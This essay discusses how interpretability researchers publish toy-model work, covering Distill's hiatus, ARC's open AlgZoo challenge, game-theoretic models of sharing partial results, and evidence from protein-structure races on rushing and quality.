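Distill stopped accepting new submissions in July 2021 and announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite. Two of the four people who drafted the announcement, Olah and Cammarata, had also written *Zoom In*. Distill (2021) gives burnout as a central reason for the hiatus. The editors were volunteers, and they had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, improving the diagrams and writing, which was about as much work as writing a short article. They also had to reject submissions from some of the people they were mentoring. When they published their own articles in the journal,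 critics saw a conflict of interest.

They had also stopped believing in the plan behind the journal, which was to earn academic credit for unusual work, such as interactive explanations, by giving it a proper journal. They found that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that having a journal did not persuade conservative ones. Such articles were scarce because of the effort they took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required.

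The editors concluded that most authors would do better to publish their own work. They argued that authors have a strong reason to gather comments from colleagues quickly, and that colleagues give more useful advice when they don't also have to decide whether to accept the paper. This seems right about improving the writing but is less convincing about catching errors, since an author's colleagues often share the author's assumptions. In the case of the card-shuffling networks, the team that challenged the first explanation had no members in common with the original team.

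Distill's level of polish was too much for a small group of volunteers, though the editors still thought the journal had produced a lot of value. A toy-model researcher who accepts that standard should expect to spend weeks on presentation, which will add nothing to the explanation unless writing exposes a gap in it.

### Stopping honestly and handing over

The main advantage of a quick blog post is that a researcher can stop without pretending to have finished. In its post about AlgZoo, for example, ARC said openly that it had failed to understand its 432-parameter network. It would have been difficult to base a conference paper on that failure.

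ARC also published the network's weights, code for loading them, its working notes and a numerical target, so readers could start where its researchers had stopped. One reader posted partial findings in the comments because they wouldn't have time to continue for a couple of days. The findings were much too limited for a paper, but they were enough to save the next person some work. Martin Keane answered a follow-up question with a new analysis, an exchange that could easily have taken months in a journal.

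The handover succeeded in that other people made progress ARC hadn't, though they didn't meet the challenge. But the invitation was unusually attractive because it came from a well-known organisation and set a precise challenge. A newcomer who posts a partly explained network with no code and no target shouldn't expect the same response.

Follow-up work can also appear in a different format from the original. Anthropic's paper introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading a model's intermediate concepts. A LessWrong post then described a variant, the R-lens, which was meant to work better in a model's early layers. Kola Ayonrinde built that improvement into the J++ lens, which Anthropic announced in a short Circuits Update with a link to a longer forum post. The update credits the R-lens, which the J++ lens replaced.

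### When it pays to share a partial result

Philosophers of science have modelled the choice between publishing a partial result and withholding it. *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (Boyer, 2013) begins with the example of the laser. In 1958, Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published their theoretical design before trying to build one. They got a patent and the credit for the idea, but their paper started a race among American laboratories, which Theodore Maiman won by building the first working laser in 1960.

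To see how the model works, suppose two equally able researchers, Ana and Ben, are studying the same network. The first step, a partial explanation, is worth v₁ in credit, and the second, a complete explanation, is worth v₂. The steps are equally hard, and only the first person to publish a step gets credit for it. Ana has just completed the first step and Ben hasn't.

If Ana publishes, she gets v₁. But Ben can now read her result and start the second step level with her, so she has an even chance of winning v₂. Her expected credit is

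v₁ + v₂/2.

If she keeps quiet, there is an even chance that she completes the second step before Ben completes the first, in which case she gets the credit for both. Otherwise Ben publishes the first step and takes v₁, and they compete for v₂ on equal terms. Her expected credit is then

½(v₁ + v₂) + ½(v₂/2) = v₁/2 + 3v₂/4.

Publishing is better as long as v₂ is less than twice v₁:

| Credit for the first step | Credit for the second step | Ana publishes now | Ana waits |
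|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 35 |

Boyer's model divides time into periods, and its exact threshold is (2 − p)/(1 − p) times v₁, where p is the chance of completing a step in one period. When the steps are hard, p is small and the threshold is close to 2v₁. The same threshold applies to difficulty, so if both steps earn the same credit but the second is more than about twice as easy, Ana should wait.

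Boyer then imagines a new journal that accepts results half the usual size. If the two halves of a step are equally hard and earn equal credit, researchers should publish each half as soon as they have it. A forum is much like this journal, and gives people a reason to publish earlier even if they care only about their own reputation. Results can't be divided forever, because somebody has to write and read them all.

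*Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) extends the argument to any number of researchers who work at different speeds. "Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the norm that scientists share their findings. In Heesen's model, if later stages never earn more credit per expected week of work than earlier ones, the only stable outcome is that everyone publishes every stage immediately.

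In one of his examples, two stages are worth 16 units of credit each, but the second takes a third as long, which breaks the condition. If both researchers share, each expects 16 units. If only one keeps the first stage secret, that researcher expects 17 and the other expects 15. So both keep it secret, and each again expects 16, while everyone else waits longer for the result.

Work that is too small to publish earns no credit, and Heesen cites surveys in which scientists share such work much less. He suggests giving credit for smaller publications and for sharing details. Forums provide some of this credit, though a hiring committee may not count a good comment.

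The incentives could also lead researchers to withhold some of their best partial results. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* studies companies competing to develop a product and finds that, when competition in the market is weak, the leader discloses promising intermediate results but may keep very good ones secret. Alignment researchers aren't selling a product based on a toy model, so this finding applies mostly to companies that build interpretability tools.

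### Who gets credit for finishing?

These models explain why researchers share unfinished work, but they can't show whether anyone finishes it. In Boyer's model, researchers lose nothing by continuing and always do so. In Heesen's, they always complete the project eventually, though he notes that real projects sometimes fail.

Suppose instead that researchers can switch to another network. A partial explanation takes two weeks on average and earns 10 units of credit, or 5 units a week. Completing it takes another eight weeks. If completion earns less than 40 units, it earns less than 5 units a week, so someone who cares only about credit should publish the partial explanation and start on a new network. If completion earns more than 80 units, it earns over twice as much per week as the partial explanation, and by the reasoning in Ana's case, a researcher with one equal rival should keep the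 partial explanation secret. Researchers have a reason both to share and to finish only if completion earns between 40 and 80 units.

This calculation ignores the time it takes to switch networks and the chance that the explanation can't be completed, but it shows why easier publishing can't solve the whole problem. If readers treat the first neat post as the discovery and the complete explanation as a detail, they will get many first posts and few complete explanations. In the one-prize model of search, cutting the value of a breakthrough from 20 to 10 reduces the time a researcher should spend from 5.5 weeks to 1.6, even though the problem is no harder. An early post that receives half the credit would similarly reduce the time worth spending for everyone who might have continued the work, including the post's author.

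Researchers who publish second may lose less credit than they expect. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races between teams trying to publish the structure of the same protein. The losing teams received 21% fewer citations than the winners, while scientists had expected a loss of 59%, according to an article quoted by iSchools, an association of information schools. If alignment researchers are similarly pessimistic, some of them may be avoiding worthwhile follow-ups. But the losing teams had nearly finished when they lost, and someone who starts from another person's post a year later could get much less credit.

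Researchers can change this balance through their posts, without any new institution. ARC made a complete answer to its challenge valuable by announcing in advance that such an answer would be a major breakthrough. Someone abandoning a less famous network could offer co-authorship to whoever completes the explanation, or promise to link to the result from the original post.

### What racing did to protein structures

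A researcher worried about losing credit may also publish before the work is good enough. This is hard to measure in most fields because researchers have no agreed way to score a paper's quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found an exception in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

Biologists grow a crystal of a protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. Spending longer on the crystal or the model usually gives a better structure. They upload the structure to the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks quality scores that they can't adjust, such as how much detail the X-ray data show and how well the model fits the data.

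Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. They used facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how many citations each structure would attract. Compared with structures at the 10th percentile of predicted citations, those at the 90th were about 60% more likely to be part of a race. Researchers completed them about two and a half months faster, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

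Important proteins might also be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, which reduced the difference in quality by only about 10%. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and care less about being first. In these groups, quality fell less as the protein's importance rose, which suggests that competition caused much of the decline elsewhere.

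This comparison is also relevant to blog posts, because releasing results quickly and usually without a paper didn't lead to poor work when the scientists had little reason to race. The structural-genomics groups wrote a paper about only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, and uploaded their results more than a year sooner on average. Their work on promising proteins was still better than that of other scientists.

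In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Participants expected to submit in 11 months if they were told that a rival was very likely, and in 17 months if they were told that one was unlikely. Those told that a rival was very likely also planned fewer quality checks, by 3.4% on the researchers' index. A larger survey found effects in the same direction in most other fields. Answers about imagined projects are weaker evidence than the structures themselves, but the two agree.

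The best later versions, made by other scientists, closed about 75% of the gap in quality, but they appeared on average 4.1 years after the first structure. Improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

They contrast this with a survey of bird eggs from 1960. If its author had rushed and covered half as many species, someone else could have added the rest. A toy-model post can be like the egg survey if it includes the weights, because the next researcher can check the descriptions of neurons and add more. It is more like the crystal if the author deleted the network, or if the central idea is wrong and others have built on it.

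Few toy models attract two teams at once, so most authors have little reason to race. The results from proteins are more relevant to the few networks and questions that everyone considers important, where a rushed explanation would also mislead the most people.

### Mistakes and how long they last

Publication in a careful journal doesn't guarantee that an interpretation is correct. *Zoom In* appeared in Distill, a journal with high standards of explanation, and its car-to-dog circuit became the standard example of superposition. Six years later, Cammarata withdrew his interpretation of the circuit in an informal essay.

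Goodfire's self-published companion paper to that essay was corrected much faster. Within weeks, an online post pointed out that the paper's figure for the share of neurons that can be switched off left out part of the model.

These two cases don't show that errors are corrected faster in posts than in journals. Anyone with the model could recompute Goodfire's percentage, while the circuit's meaning was a matter of interpretation. Goodfire's claim was also famous. Distill's editors noticed that reviewers put in far more effort when they felt their review mattered to the community and would count as a scientific contribution. Open criticism after publication is therefore likely to work well for a controversial essay but badly for an ordinary toy-model post, which may get only a few polite comments.

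Nobody seems to have counted how often alignment posts lead to follow-ups, replications or corrections. Counting published corrections would miss the errors in posts that nobody checked. Someone could choose 200 interpretability posts at random and rerun the main experiment in each, which AI agents have made much easier. If 20 failed, the true failure rate would probably be between 7% and 15%. The number of posts with too little code or data to rerun would also be worth reporting, since nobody could easily finish those investigations either.
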